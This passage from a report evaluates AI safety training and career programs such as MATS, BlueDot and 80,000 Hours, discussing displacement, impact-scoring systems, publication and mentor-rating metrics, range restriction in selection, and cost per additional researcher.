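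This is better evidence than a placement rate because it rules out the possibility that the employer was already considering the same person. It doesn't rule out displacement, since the employer might otherwise have hired another excellent candidate. Economists have found displacement in an experiment with job seekers.

The discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit included an easy way to estimate how much a program improves hiring. Whenever an organization hires one of the program's alumni, the program could ask the hiring manager who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this person hadn't applied. Suppose managers answer for 40 alumni. For 20 they would have hired somebody just as good, for 12 somebody weaker, and for eight they would have left the job empty. The alumni in the last two groups then improved the staffing of 20 of the 40 jobs. If half of those 20 alumni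 would have got the job without the program, the program gets credit for the other ten.

Managers aren't neutral, though, because they have reason to think the choice they just made was clearly right, and some will also have mentored the person they hired. Asking for the finalists' scores would partly check for this bias. It would also help to know whether the runner-up came through another fellowship, since the two programs would then be substitutes.

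In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organizations described what they look for and how people can prepare. The programs they mentioned several times were, from most to least often, BlueDot's courses, Talos, MATS, GovAI's fellowships, ERA and Pivotal. 80,000 Hours gives no counts, so the differences may be tiny. BlueDot's first place is still striking, because only five of the 329 people in the 2023 survey had named its course. Both results could be right, since the leaders were advising newcomers in 2025 and the earlier respondents were explaining their own careers. A leader can also recommend a course because its best graduates are good, whether or not the course made them so.

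MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. When assessing candidates, they put most weight on having worked with the person or on a reference from someone they trust, and a fellowship supplies both. This supports the view that screening is a large part of what fellowships offer. Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Others thought three months was often too short to tell who could work independently.

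Employers have also estimated the dollar value of hires. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a 2024 meeting of leaders in effective altruism. *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* reports that the average value of a hire to an organization was $272,222 for a junior role and $1,450,000 for a senior one. These figures compare making a hire with leaving the role empty. The gain from choosing one candidate over another depends heavily on how good the runner-up is. If the runner-up for the junior role would have been worth 90% as much, choosing the better candidate gained the organization only about $27,000. The sample is very small and covers more than AI safety.

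80,000 Hours thinks the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often significant, and says the few applicants who have what an employer wants tend to get several offers. But its illustration of BlueDot's impact doesn't adjust for displacement. It takes nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time safety roles, assumes the courses made each about 10% more likely to join the field, and arrives at nearly 100 careers.

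### Where jobs are hard to fill

Displacement should be most common where good applicants outnumber jobs. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is the fullest attempt to identify where that is. It reviews about three years of posts and documents, which she collected in late April 2026. She estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships this year. Kairos and Constellation give a similar estimate of about 2,000 research fellows, and expect only around 300 in other fellowships.

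The shortage of supervisors that Żurek describes limits how many beginners the field can employ. If 100 senior researchers can each supervise three juniors, there are 300 junior jobs, whether fellowships train 500 people or 1,000. Training more people would give employers a better choice of candidates but would not create jobs, except for graduates who can work alone or start an organization. Adding one research manager would make room for three more juniors.

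She finds shortages elsewhere too. She cites Hazell's estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, and they pass up promising projects for lack of time. Organizations also struggle to find field-builders, as well as operations staff. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run the fellowship attracted only a few qualified people. An alum who took that job would probably have displaced nobody, but a program that counts only research placements might leave them out.

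Żurek says many research fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, but many also take fewer people than they have room for. Either few applicants are good enough, or the programs are failing to recognize those who are. She suspects programs reject many promising people for fairly random reasons.

Żurek's review is useful, but its sources overlap. Much of the case for a shortage of supervisors comes from MATS's interviews, and Żurek warns that she relied heavily on material from MATS and from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. MATS trains researchers and Coefficient Giving pays for much of that training, though neither would obviously benefit from a finding that supervisors are scarce. Żurek had been in the field for only four months, and some of her evidence is unpublished. She is least sure about policy jobs, and she found no solid evidence on whether there are too few founders.

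Employers already have records that could test her conclusions, including how long each job stayed open, whether they had to advertise it again, and how many applicants they considered good enough. If junior research jobs fill within weeks from a long list of strong candidates while operations jobs stay open for months, a placement in operations probably adds more to the field than a placement rate suggests, because the rate counts every placement equally.

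## Scoring career changes by expected impact

Some organizations score each career change by how much good they expect it to do, then add up the scores, to avoid counting every placement equally. 80,000 Hours has done this the longest. It advises people on several causes, with AI safety as its top priority for much of that time, and has written openly about how its scores went wrong.

### From plan changes to points

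A plan change is a change in someone's intended or actual career that they attribute to an advice or training organization. 80,000 Hours at first counted a plan change whenever its work shifted someone's confidence in a career path, cause or next step by at least 20%. This was hard to measure, so in 2015 it adopted a simpler test, described in *New definition of a significant plan change*. People had to say that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Someone who only felt surer of their existing plan would not count, but a mathematician who decided to switch to economics would, as would someone who kept their job but gave away an extra 10% of their income.

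Staff could update this count every month, but it didn't measure what the changes were worth. An early evaluation, 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, estimated that 107 of the changes would redirect at least 85 years of labor over the next four years, about five times what the organization had spent. To break even, the redirected work would only have to be about 20% more valuable than what people would otherwise have done. But if half of those 85 years would have gone to the new careers anyway, the required gain doubles to about 40%.

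In October 2015, 80,000 Hours began scoring each plan change as 0.1, 1 or 10, and called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". According to 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes*, a typical 10 went to someone who, largely because of its advice, went to work at a highly effective organization such as GiveWell or began donating over $100,000 a year. A typical 1 went to someone who had pledged to give away part of their income or had moved into research on a pressing problem. A typical 0.1 went to someone who had taken a job that built useful skills but had no obvious focus on a pressing problem.

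The 453 plan changes recorded by the end of 2015 scored a total of 606.6 points under this system, or about 1.3 each. (The yearly figures add up to 600.6, so one of the numbers is probably a typo.) The average fell sharply over time, from almost five points each for the 26 changes recorded by the end of 2013 (125 points in total) to less than one each for the 353 recorded in 2015 (about 327 points).

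Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2015, the total cost to date per plan change fell by 81%, from £5,661 to £1,088, while the cost per point fell by only 30%, from £1,177 to £821. Much of the growth in plan changes came from smaller ones, so a donor who saw only the count would have overestimated how much more efficient the organization had become. Some of the newer changes may have earned few points simply because they hadn't had time to produce results.

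### Higher grades and donor dollars

80,000 Hours aimed to triple its monthly points over 2016, and reached that target in November with about 150 a month (80,000 Hours, 2016). For 2017 it aimed to triple them again while focusing on changes that would score 10, but had to drop the target halfway through the year. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* explains that its planned projects were better at producing changes that scored 1, and that those that scored 10 took one to three years to appear. The scale also gave too little credit to the most valuable changes.

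80,000 Hours then added grades of 100 and 1,000. In 2018 it dropped the 0.1 grade and started recording negative scores for people whose careers it had made worse. The table combines 80,000 Hours' cases and counts for that year with the weights it thought would be more accurate.

| Grade | Typical case | Recorded by end of 2018 | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledged to give 10% of income to charity | 1,986 | 0.7 |
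| 10 | Started graduate school, aiming to work on AI safety | 133 | 10 |
| 100 | Became an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI | 20 | 150 |
| 1,000 | Like a 100, but with about ten times the impact | 1 | 2,000 |

The grades are expected values, so a 10 could mean that someone has roughly a 10% chance of succeeding in a job worth 100. They also allow for people who would have made the same move later. 80,000 Hours (2019) gives Michael Page as an example of the kind of change it scored at 100. Page was a lawyer who donated much of his income. He switched to working on problems directly after reading an 80,000 Hours article, and later advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had led him to switch two years earlier than he otherwise would have.

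80,000 Hours also tried to convert points into "donor dollars", each worth roughly as much as $1 given to a fund for improving the long-term future. It originally intended a career change scored 100 to be worth $1 million to $10 million. The donors and researchers it asked typically valued getting someone into such a role several years sooner at $1 million to $3 million. 80,000 Hours valued the average change scored 1 at about $7,000, so a hundred such changes would be worth $700,000, less than a single change scored 100. This is why the revised weights are further apart.

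The total score depends more on a few people when the gaps between weights are larger. The 21 career changes graded 100 or 1,000 were about 1% of those recorded, but they accounted for around half of the points under the original weights and about 70% under the revised ones.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours recorded 23% fewer points than in 2017, mainly because one person earned a score of 1,000 in 2017 and nobody did in 2018. Excluding that person, points rose by 31%, and the number of 100s rose from two to ten. Neither trend shows much about the quality of the advice given in 2018, because people who earned a 100 did so an average of 1.2 years after being advised, and sometimes more than three years after. Advice from 2014 to 2016 had produced about one point per hour, compared with 0.3 for advice from 2018. The organization thought this was mainly because the later group had had less time to change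 careers.

The number of career changes at each score also changed when staff collected or scored them differently. 80,000 Hours removed several prominent requests for feedback from its website, and the number of people filling in its impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909. This drop was probably the main reason it recorded 145 fewer career changes scored 1. Staff had also become stricter about what deserved a 10, which may have lowered the number of 10s by about 20%.

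### The scores that failed a second check

Every score depended on a guess about what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. To allow for this, staff reduced the value of a career change by between less than 20% and more than 80%. The same new job could therefore be worth 80 points for one person and 20 for another.

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked more detailed questions about 80,000 Hours' role. Several said it had played a much smaller role than it had claimed. When 80,000 Hours reviewed its own cases, five that had scored at least 100 did not meet its new standard. It concluded that it had been "overly credulous", especially about people who already had ties to effective altruism and might otherwise have changed careers with someone else's help. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation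 had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

Whether an error of that size matters depends on whether the points are valued in money or labor. 80,000 Hours had estimated that generating 100 points took $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time. If 100 points were worth $1 million, half that value would still be 11 times the financial cost. But 80,000 Hours preferred to compare labor, and thought the median 100 points added at least a year of work about as valuable as that of its own staff, or 2.2 years for each year spent. Halving that leaves 1.1 years, which is barely more than the staff time alone, so a donor who preferred this comparison could come to doubt the whole case.

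80,000 Hours also found that it had misjudged the value of getting people into roles sooner. Someone who enters a field two years later may arrive with two more years of useful experience, and 80,000 Hours had not properly subtracted the value of that experience. Many of its donors had also never found the points useful.

### Two measures instead of one

In 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one staff-year building two replacements. One covers the small number of "top plan changes" that account for most of the expected value. Staff write an in-depth case study of each change and convert it into discounted impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs). These are extra years of work at the level someone reaches at their career peak, with more weight for more valuable work and less for work further in the future. For example, if a change adds four peak years, an evaluator thinks the work is half as valuable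 as the benchmark, and discounting removes a quarter of what remains, the change is worth 4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.5 DIPYs.

An outside researcher objected that the weight for the value of the work is probably the biggest source of uncertainty. Raising it from 0.5 to 5 in this example would give 15 DIPYs instead of 1.5, and people disagree by that much about the value of different causes. Someone who thinks that a safety job at an AI company speeds up dangerous technology would give it a negative weight. The Center for AI Safety's quality-adjusted research years, which weight research similarly, have the same problem.

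The person responsible for impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until late 2022 later listed the main problems with DIPYs. The estimates lag by years and take hundreds of hours to produce. Staff conduct most of the interviews, and interviewees may want to please them. The organization can't publish the case studies. The measure also captures only a small fraction of the organization's impact and leaves out side effects on others. Agreement between raters was fairly low, and the same rater could reach different answers at different times.

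The evaluator did not report how often raters agreed, but even rare disagreements can matter when one grade is worth ten times the one below it. Suppose two people use the older points system to score 100 changes. They both score 99 of them as 1s, but one rater gives the last a 10 and the other gives it a 100. Their totals are 109 and 199, even though they agreed on 99% of the changes.

The other replacement, the criteria-based plan change, avoids most of these judgments. Someone counts if they have started a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. Staff can apply this rule faster and more consistently, and donors can understand it more easily. In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported 188 of these changes. It also added 12 top plan changes and removed one that no longer qualified.

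In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but only 266 of them met the criteria. The organization caused about 80 of these changes if each person had a 30% chance of not making the change otherwise, and all 266 if each had a 100% chance. The count also gives every new job equal weight, which is the problem that points were meant to solve. Staff therefore still had to judge which changes mattered most. They read the responses and found 19 that seemed to be the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and another 69 that were moderately impressive, together about a third of the 266.

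### What 80,000 Hours reports now

By early 2023, 80,000 Hours hadn't analyzed its top plan changes since 2020, and it relied on several kinds of evidence rather than one main number. In 2025 it began to focus on helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Koehler, who works there, explains that its proxy for doing good used to be career changes in any of several causes, and is now helping people make AGI go well. Staff now have fewer causes to weigh against each other, which narrows one of the old disagreements, but a donor who doubts that the AI work does good still has to compare causes.

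80,000 Hours (2025) reviewed the period from 2023 to mid-2025 but gave no total for any of its three career-change measures. It reported that people spent about 579,000 hours with its content in 2024 and that advisers held 1,317 calls, which users rated 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness. It knew of 142 people who had found jobs or other opportunities through its job board that year. Its headhunters had run 491 searches since 2023 and knew of 24 placements in which a search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches.

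80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) also reports about 181 job-board placements, identified by surveying 91 organizations, and 647 "strong new leads" from headhunting, meaning people whom a hiring manager contacted and hadn't known about before. These are much quicker to count than DIPYs. Leads are less likely than job-board placements to be people the employer would have found anyway, but they may not be hired. Applicants who saw a vacancy on the job board might otherwise have seen it on the employer's website.

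80,000 Hours still evaluates whom it reaches. Its newsletter list doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, to about 563,000 people, while it spent heavily on advertising. In 2025, it concluded from an internal analysis that the ads weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million, although subscriber growth alone would have supported an increase.

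### Scores at other organizations

Impact Academy, which ran a fellowship called Future Academy, based its score partly on the old 80,000 Hours points. Schmidt, in *Description of primary metric [External]*, calls it the "counterfactual expected career contribution". Staff place each fellow in a category before and after the program, from below 0 for a harmful career to 1,000 for someone among the best in the world at what they do. They then multiply the difference by the program's estimated influence:

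$$\text{score}=(\text{value after}-\text{value before})\times\text{influence}$$

In Schmidt's example, an imaginary fellow named Alice starts at 2 because she may have an impactful career but seems unlikely to choose one of the academy's priorities. She ends at 10 because she is applying for a junior job in a priority area. If the program was 10% responsible, its score is (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8 points. Influence can only be 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, so rating the program "substantially" responsible (0.5) instead of "somewhat" (0.1) raises the score fivefold, to 4.

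Subtracting the starting value stops a program from taking credit for people who were already doing well when they arrived. But staff base the first rating on an application form and the second on months of knowing the person. If Alice had been a 10 all along and staff only discovered it during the program, the formula would count the higher rating as progress. Staff also adjust the categories using their impressions of each fellow's morality, reasoning, well-being and ability to excel, so two people with identical jobs can receive different scores. These traits may well affect how much good someone does, but outsiders can't check the ratings, and the people who make them also run the program.

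Animal Advocacy Careers (AAC) bases its unit on a typical job, which is easier to picture than a donor dollar. AAC's *Appendix* defines one ICAP as the impact of bringing a top candidate "from seemingly nowhere" into an average role at a high-impact animal charity. AAC still has to decide how many average roles an executive director is worth. It considers how many people changed careers, how likely they were to enter the movement anyway, and how much value they add. AAC replaced a simple count with this measure in 2021, and found it helpful for comparing programs that fill hard-to-hire leadership roles with those that serve many junior people who were already considering a switch.

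High Impact Professionals, another career-advice organization, publishes simpler figures. It says that in 2025 it supported more than 50 career transitions and about 70 pledges to donate. It estimates that these and its other activities produced $2.5 million in counterfactual impact, 16.2 times what it put in. Because that total combines careers with donations, readers can't tell from it how much value the organization assigns to a career change. High Impact Professionals also removed a few transitions it had counted earlier because they never happened. Any program that counts planned career changes should expect to make similar corrections.

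Probably Good reports helping more than 85 people move into impactful careers over about a year and a half, and more than 190 change their plans. It describes the 85 as 17 times its previous total, which implies an earlier total of about five. The announcement doesn't adjust these counts for changes that would have happened anyway, so a reader asked how Probably Good accounts for them. The 85 can't be compared with the 50 transitions at High Impact Professionals until both organizations say what counts as a transition and how much of each one they caused.

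Funders may not especially want a better score. For *Improving Impact Infrastructure in the Talent Space*, Wasteson Wallén and Gruban (2025) interviewed seven funders about organizations that help people with their careers. Three used past impact data as a key criterion, but even for them it wasn't the main one. Most cared more about an organization's strategy, its team and how much good it could do if it went very well. Still, all but one thought that any shared framework would need standard indicators so that they could compare organizations.

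In the discussion that followed, Wasteson Wallén suggested assigning a value to each combination of employer type and seniority, adjusting for what would have happened otherwise, and reporting the cause separately. Donors could then replace the values they disagreed with. An organization could go further by publishing, for each anonymous case, the job category, the estimated chance that the person would have made the change anyway, and the assigned value. Broad categories would protect privacy better than full case studies and still let a second rater check the scores.

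## Judging the quality of alumni research

A placement rate counts a competent junior researcher the same as someone whose work changes how AI companies test their models. Scoring careers by type of job only partly corrects this, because two people with the same job title can produce very different research. Some evaluators have therefore tried to judge the research itself, or the ability of the person doing it.

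### Publications and citations

In its 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni whether they had published anything since the program. Among people from the eighth program, 40% of those who left after the main phase and 33% of those who stayed for the extension said they had. The rates for groups from earlier programs ranged from 64% to 100%. The survey went out around the time of the eighth program, so its fellows had almost no time to publish before answering, and their lower rates are weak evidence of a decline in quality.

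MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives later figures from a publication tracker, as of around May 2026. The table combines each program with its extension.

| Program | Published, 2025 survey | Published, 2026 tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 10 of 10 (100%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| Sixth | 17 of 23 (74%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| Seventh | 22 of 30 (73%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| Eighth | 12 of 33 (36%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
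| Ninth | not surveyed | 12 of 87 (14%) |

The two sources agree closely on the sixth and seventh programs, but the rate for the eighth rose from 36% to 59%, so elapsed time probably explains much of the apparent decline. Time may not explain all of the decline, since 59% is still well below 76%. The perfect score for the fifth program came from only ten people who chose to answer.

Separate publication rates for the main phase and the extension are harder to compare. Of the fellows in MATS's sixth program, 31 of the 33 who stayed for the extension published, compared with 26 of the 42 who left. The extension gave them more time, but they may also have been stronger researchers. The share who stayed rose from 44% in the sixth program to 78% in the eighth, so the makeup of the group that leaves has probably changed. MATS could avoid both problems by reporting the share of all its fellows who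 publish within, say, 18 months of starting.

Citations take even longer to accumulate. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, alumni of the fifth program averaged more than 40 citations each, while the two groups from the seventh averaged 10 and 19. A few highly cited papers can also account for most of a group's average. Most alumni of the ninth program had published nothing, but the group averaged 2.2 citations each. People who left after the main phase of the eighth averaged only 0.9, though about half of them had published.

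MATS also advertises running totals, which rose from over 115 papers and 5,200 citations in autumn 2025 to 150 and 7,400 in its next call for applications. Its h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each, rose from 32 to 37. Old papers keep gathering citations, so the citation count and h-index would have grown even if the newest fellows had produced nothing useful. The h-index also counts a paper with 40 citations the same as one with 4,000, which is the same problem as counting jobs.

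Acceptance at a conference at least means that outside reviewers approved of the work. In the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 75% of fellows had released a paper, forum post or codebase, and 57% of those fellows, or about 15 of the 36, had work accepted at a conference. But reviewers often disagree. LawrenceC (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, mentions a Redwood Research paper that received scores of 3, 5 and 9 in its first three reviews. Acceptance rates are also hard to compare across years, because conferences' interest in the subject has grown. Safety papers made up 0.3% of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026.

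Publication rates also partly reflect whom a program admits. MATS found that application data predicted moderately well who would publish, and that for the eighth and ninth programs the best predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's earlier publications. A program could therefore raise its publication rate by admitting people who already publish. Even when a paper is good, its main idea may have come from a mentor who co-wrote it.

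Counting papers can miss much of a program's value, too. When AI Safety Camp was short of money, a critic pointed out that only two of the papers it listed dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference. An organizer replied that the list covered only work done at the camp, and that most of the value came from what alumni did afterward. One former participant's camp project was continuing at Apollo Research as proprietary work, which no list of papers would include. Early papers may also not be a good sign of a later research career. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that, among people who trained as both doctors and scientists, publications during the PhD did not predict who ended up in a research-oriented workplace.

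### Mentors' ratings

Mentors see how fellows work, including on projects that never become papers. MATS mentors rate each fellow's domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and "mission alignment" (roughly, commitment to the cause). The average of the four ratings was 7.20 out of 10 in the sixth program and 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 in the next three. MATS began to centralize its selection in the ninth program and concluded that this produced no visible jump in quality.

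The ninth program had the highest average, and mentors rated 40% of its fellows 8 or higher, compared with 25% in the eighth. That difference is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but the mentors and the rating forms also changed between programs. The average could also stay near 7 while every cohort improved, if mentors judge fellows against others they have recently worked with.

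The four ratings also contain less information than they appear to. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which looks for the combination of ratings that accounts for as much of the variation between fellows as possible. A single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of it, depending on the program. If all four ratings correlate equally with each other, at $r$, this share is

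$$\frac{1+3r}{4}$$

Unrelated ratings would give 25%. The shares MATS found correspond to correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59.

MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who has a good general impression of someone rates everything about them highly. That is plausible, but people who are good at research may in fact know more about AI safety. Ratings from one mentor can't distinguish between these explanations. MATS could test for a halo effect by having one of the four qualities assessed independently of the mentor, for instance with a written test of fellows' AI safety knowledge.

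MATS has also asked people other than mentors to review fellows' work. In winter 2023–24, alumni graded fellows' research plans and gave them a median of 76 out of 100, according to MATS. Later results suggest that such grades don't measure what mentors value. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that plan scores correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the seventh, eighth and ninth programs, and with whether a fellow later published at between −0.03 and 0.08. The reviewers may have rewarded important topics while mentors rewarded good execution, or the scores may have been mostly noise.

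MATS considers mentors' ratings the better measure. But mentors choose their own fellows, so they may be reluctant to admit a mistake, and each has only a few fellows to compare. After interviewing employers and funders, MATS recommended standardized mentor evaluations, which would at least make scores from different mentors more comparable.

### Selection scores and range restriction

If programs could predict who would do good research, differences between their alumni might mostly reflect selection. MATS (2026) tested this on several cohorts and concluded that application data explained at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The detailed results in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* are 8% for the seventh program, 34% for the eighth and 26% for the ninth. The last two exceed the stated maximum.

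The maximum is still about right, because these figures are too high. A statistical model with many predictors will fit some of the noise in a small sample. MATS used about nine predictors for the 67 fellows from the eighth program, and nine columns of random numbers would "explain" about 14% of the variation on average. The standard correction reduces the three results to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

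MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that an admitted applicant had outscored a rejected one on a coding test in 70% to 78% of random pairings, where 50% would mean the scores had no relation to admission. But among the people admitted, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Pooling the three gives about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06. MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

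These results don't show that coding ability is useless for research, because MATS has mentors' ratings only for people it admitted. Range restriction is the loss of correlation that occurs when everyone in a sample has similar scores, as happens when a program admits only strong applicants. Height matters in basketball, for example, but it may be only weakly related to performance among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a score and later performance among all applicants, and $u$ the standard deviation of scores among those admitted divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If the program selects on that score alone, and the relationship is linear with equal scatter throughout, the correlation among those admitted is

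$$r=\frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

If a program admits the top tenth of applicants on a normally distributed score, $u$, the ratio of the score's standard deviation among those admitted to that among all applicants, is about 0.41. A correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would then shrink to 0.23 among those admitted. With 70 fellows, the margin of error is about 0.24, so a score that was quite useful for choosing among applicants could easily appear worthless.

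Selecting on several qualities can make a useful score look harmful. Someone who got into MATS despite a poor coding score probably had something else to offer, such as a strong commitment to AI safety. Among those admitted, the weaker coders would then tend to be more committed, even if the two qualities were unrelated among applicants. This may be why coding scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of mission alignment (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14).

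MATS's selection for summer 2026 seems to show range restriction directly. MATS combined its ratings of each applicant into one score and used it to decide whose applications mentors would see. When an applicant whom a mentor ranked was paired at random with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. Among applicants who passed the cutoff, this fell to 68%. Part of the drop follows from the procedure itself, since mentors couldn't rank applicants whom the score had eliminated.

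In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS compared the combined score with results on a take-home test. It found almost no relationship among the 87 people who took the test, but cautions that the correlation would probably be higher among all applicants. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues found that the information emergency-medicine programs used to choose residents had little correlation with how they performed as interns, but the study had the same problem because it covered only people who had been chosen.

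The cleanest solution is to admit people with a wide range of scores. Yale's effective altruism group later admitted everyone it interviewed in one round, partly because it had found no evidence that its interview scores predicted engagement. A fellowship with few mentors is unlikely to do that, but it could look up the later research of applicants it rejected. They would supply the missing low scores, though being rejected may itself have affected their careers.

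### How first impressions held up

Experienced researchers might do better than a form or a coding test, but the little evidence on this is discouraging. In LawrenceC's post, an anonymous senior researcher tried to check their first impressions of people. They listed people they had met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and then rated how promising each seemed now, often after searching online for what the person had done since.

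For the 60 people who had been junior and already motivated by AI safety, ratings rose by an average of 0.05 points out of ten, so the researcher had not been too generous or too harsh overall. But they had misjudged individuals by much more. The individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

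The researcher gave both ratings after the fact and for that reason didn't take the result too seriously. Someone who knows how a career turned out may remember their early judgment as more accurate than it was, in which case the real errors were larger. Some of the change may also reflect real improvement in the people rated. The impressions came from meetings, so a mentor who works with someone for ten weeks should judge them more accurately.

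LawrenceC's other examples include Beth Barnes, who thinks she probably fell short of the usual standard on a bootcamp's coding test. She got in anyway and later led the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI risks. Her story shows that a low score can underrate an applicant, but we can't tell from such examples how often this happens, since LawrenceC heard mainly from people who had succeeded.

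### When a few people do most of the good

The two people the senior researcher underrated may matter more than the other 58. After its summer 2023 program, MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows would produce most of the cohort's impact. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programs thinks the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined.

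If so, cohort averages would vary widely even with a perfect measure of research quality. Suppose one fellow in 60 does work worth 100 units and everyone else does work worth one. In cohorts of 60, about 36% will have no outstanding fellow and an average of 1 unit. Another 37% will have exactly one and an average of 2.65, and the rest will have at least two and an average of 4.3 or more. The program is identical for all of them, but a funder who compared two cohorts could easily conclude that one was several times better. Even across the 446 fellows MATS had trained by its call for summer 2026, the average would have a margin of error of about ±1.2 units.

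Medians and publication rates are more stable, but only because they don't reflect how good the best work is. Evaluators could instead study the few most successful alumni in depth, including what would have happened to them without the program. This could show whether the program deserves credit for their success, but not how often it produces such people.

One way to find these alumni is to look at the organizations they founded. MATS's reported 10% founder rate covers only startups still active, but it counts people, so three alumni who start one company count three times. The same organization can also appear on more than one program's list. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, lists PRISM Eval among organizations its fellows founded, and one of PRISM Eval's founders also credited MATS. A count of founders gives a two-person startup the same weight as Apollo Research. It would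 be more informative to also report how long each organization has lasted, how many people it employs, and whether anyone uses its work.

### Blind expert review

MATS has called defining good alignment research "very complicated", and researchers disagree fundamentally about which work is good. In the discussion of *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, one reader said that many safety researchers think most of the work by some of their colleagues is useless or even harmful. Another said that people asked how many technical alignment research agendas they believe in often answer fewer than five or ten. Reviewers who all belong to one school of thought could therefore give low scores to every alum from another.

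The first reader suggested judging junior researchers on skills useful across many research agendas. Reviewers could score how well someone carried out a project separately from how much they think the project matters. They may agree fairly well on whether an experiment supports its conclusion, even if they disagree about whether it was worth running. A funder could then apply its own view of which topics matter.

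Kidd has suggested having a panel of experts assess fellows' research at the end of a program. To measure the program's effect and not just the fellows' ability, the panel would also need to assess work by similar people who did not attend. Names and affiliations would need to be removed from all the work so that reviewers don't favor MATS fellows or a famous mentor, though they might still recognize published papers. Each reviewer would need to see a similar mix of work from both groups.

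Using several reviewers would reduce the noise. If two reviewers' scores typically correlate at $r$, the average of $k$ reviewers would correlate with the average of another $k$ similar reviewers at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If a single reviewer's score has a reliability of $r=0.3$, averaging the scores of four reviewers per project would raise the reliability to about 0.63. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the reviewers share, so the panel would have to include people who disagree about what research is useful, and should publish the spread of their scores.

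The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research it considers important. According to *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, its reviewers give numerical ratings, assess specific claims and make predictions, and the project is testing whether AI models can produce comparable reviews. If they can, reviewing hundreds of alumni and comparison projects would be much cheaper, but a program would first have to check the models against human experts on AI safety work.

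## Cost per researcher and talent multipliers

Training programs compete for money with each other and with grants that simply pay people to do research, so funders need to know what a program's results cost. Let $C$ be the program's cost, $N$ the number of participants, and $q$ the counterfactual conversion rate, meaning the share of participants who become AI safety researchers because of the program. Then

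$$\text{cost per additional researcher}=\frac{C}{N\times q}$$

A program can look up its cost and its number of participants, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the conversion rate. Suppose a program spends $1 million on 100 people. If half of them become researchers because of it, each one costs $20,000. At 10% the cost is $100,000, and at 2% it is $500,000. For BlueDot's 2022 course, counting 20 newcomers instead of 105 made the estimated cost of each about five times as high. ML4Good publishes a full cost per outcome, but it has no comparison group, so the share of those outcomes it caused is also uncertain.

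Averaging the possible costs per researcher also gives the wrong answer. If rates of 2% and 18% are equally likely, the program produces ten researchers on average, or one per $100,000. The average of the two costs ($500,000 and about $56,000) is $278,000, which makes the program look almost three times as expensive as it is. Funders can avoid this by averaging researchers per million dollars instead.

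### Arb's study of AI Safety Camp

In 2024, Arb Research published an unusually detailed attempt to estimate AI Safety Camp's conversion rate. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin wrote the study, which the camp's organizers had commissioned. They assumed that the camp mattered mainly by producing researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, so they didn't try to value acceleration.

They first surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 answers, from about 10% of the total. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Four out of 24 is 17%, but people with strong feelings about the camp were probably more likely to answer. If the camp converted nobody who didn't answer, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. That is a true minimum only if the four were right about themselves.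 (The study later mentions five people who called the camp pivotal, which would make it 2%.)

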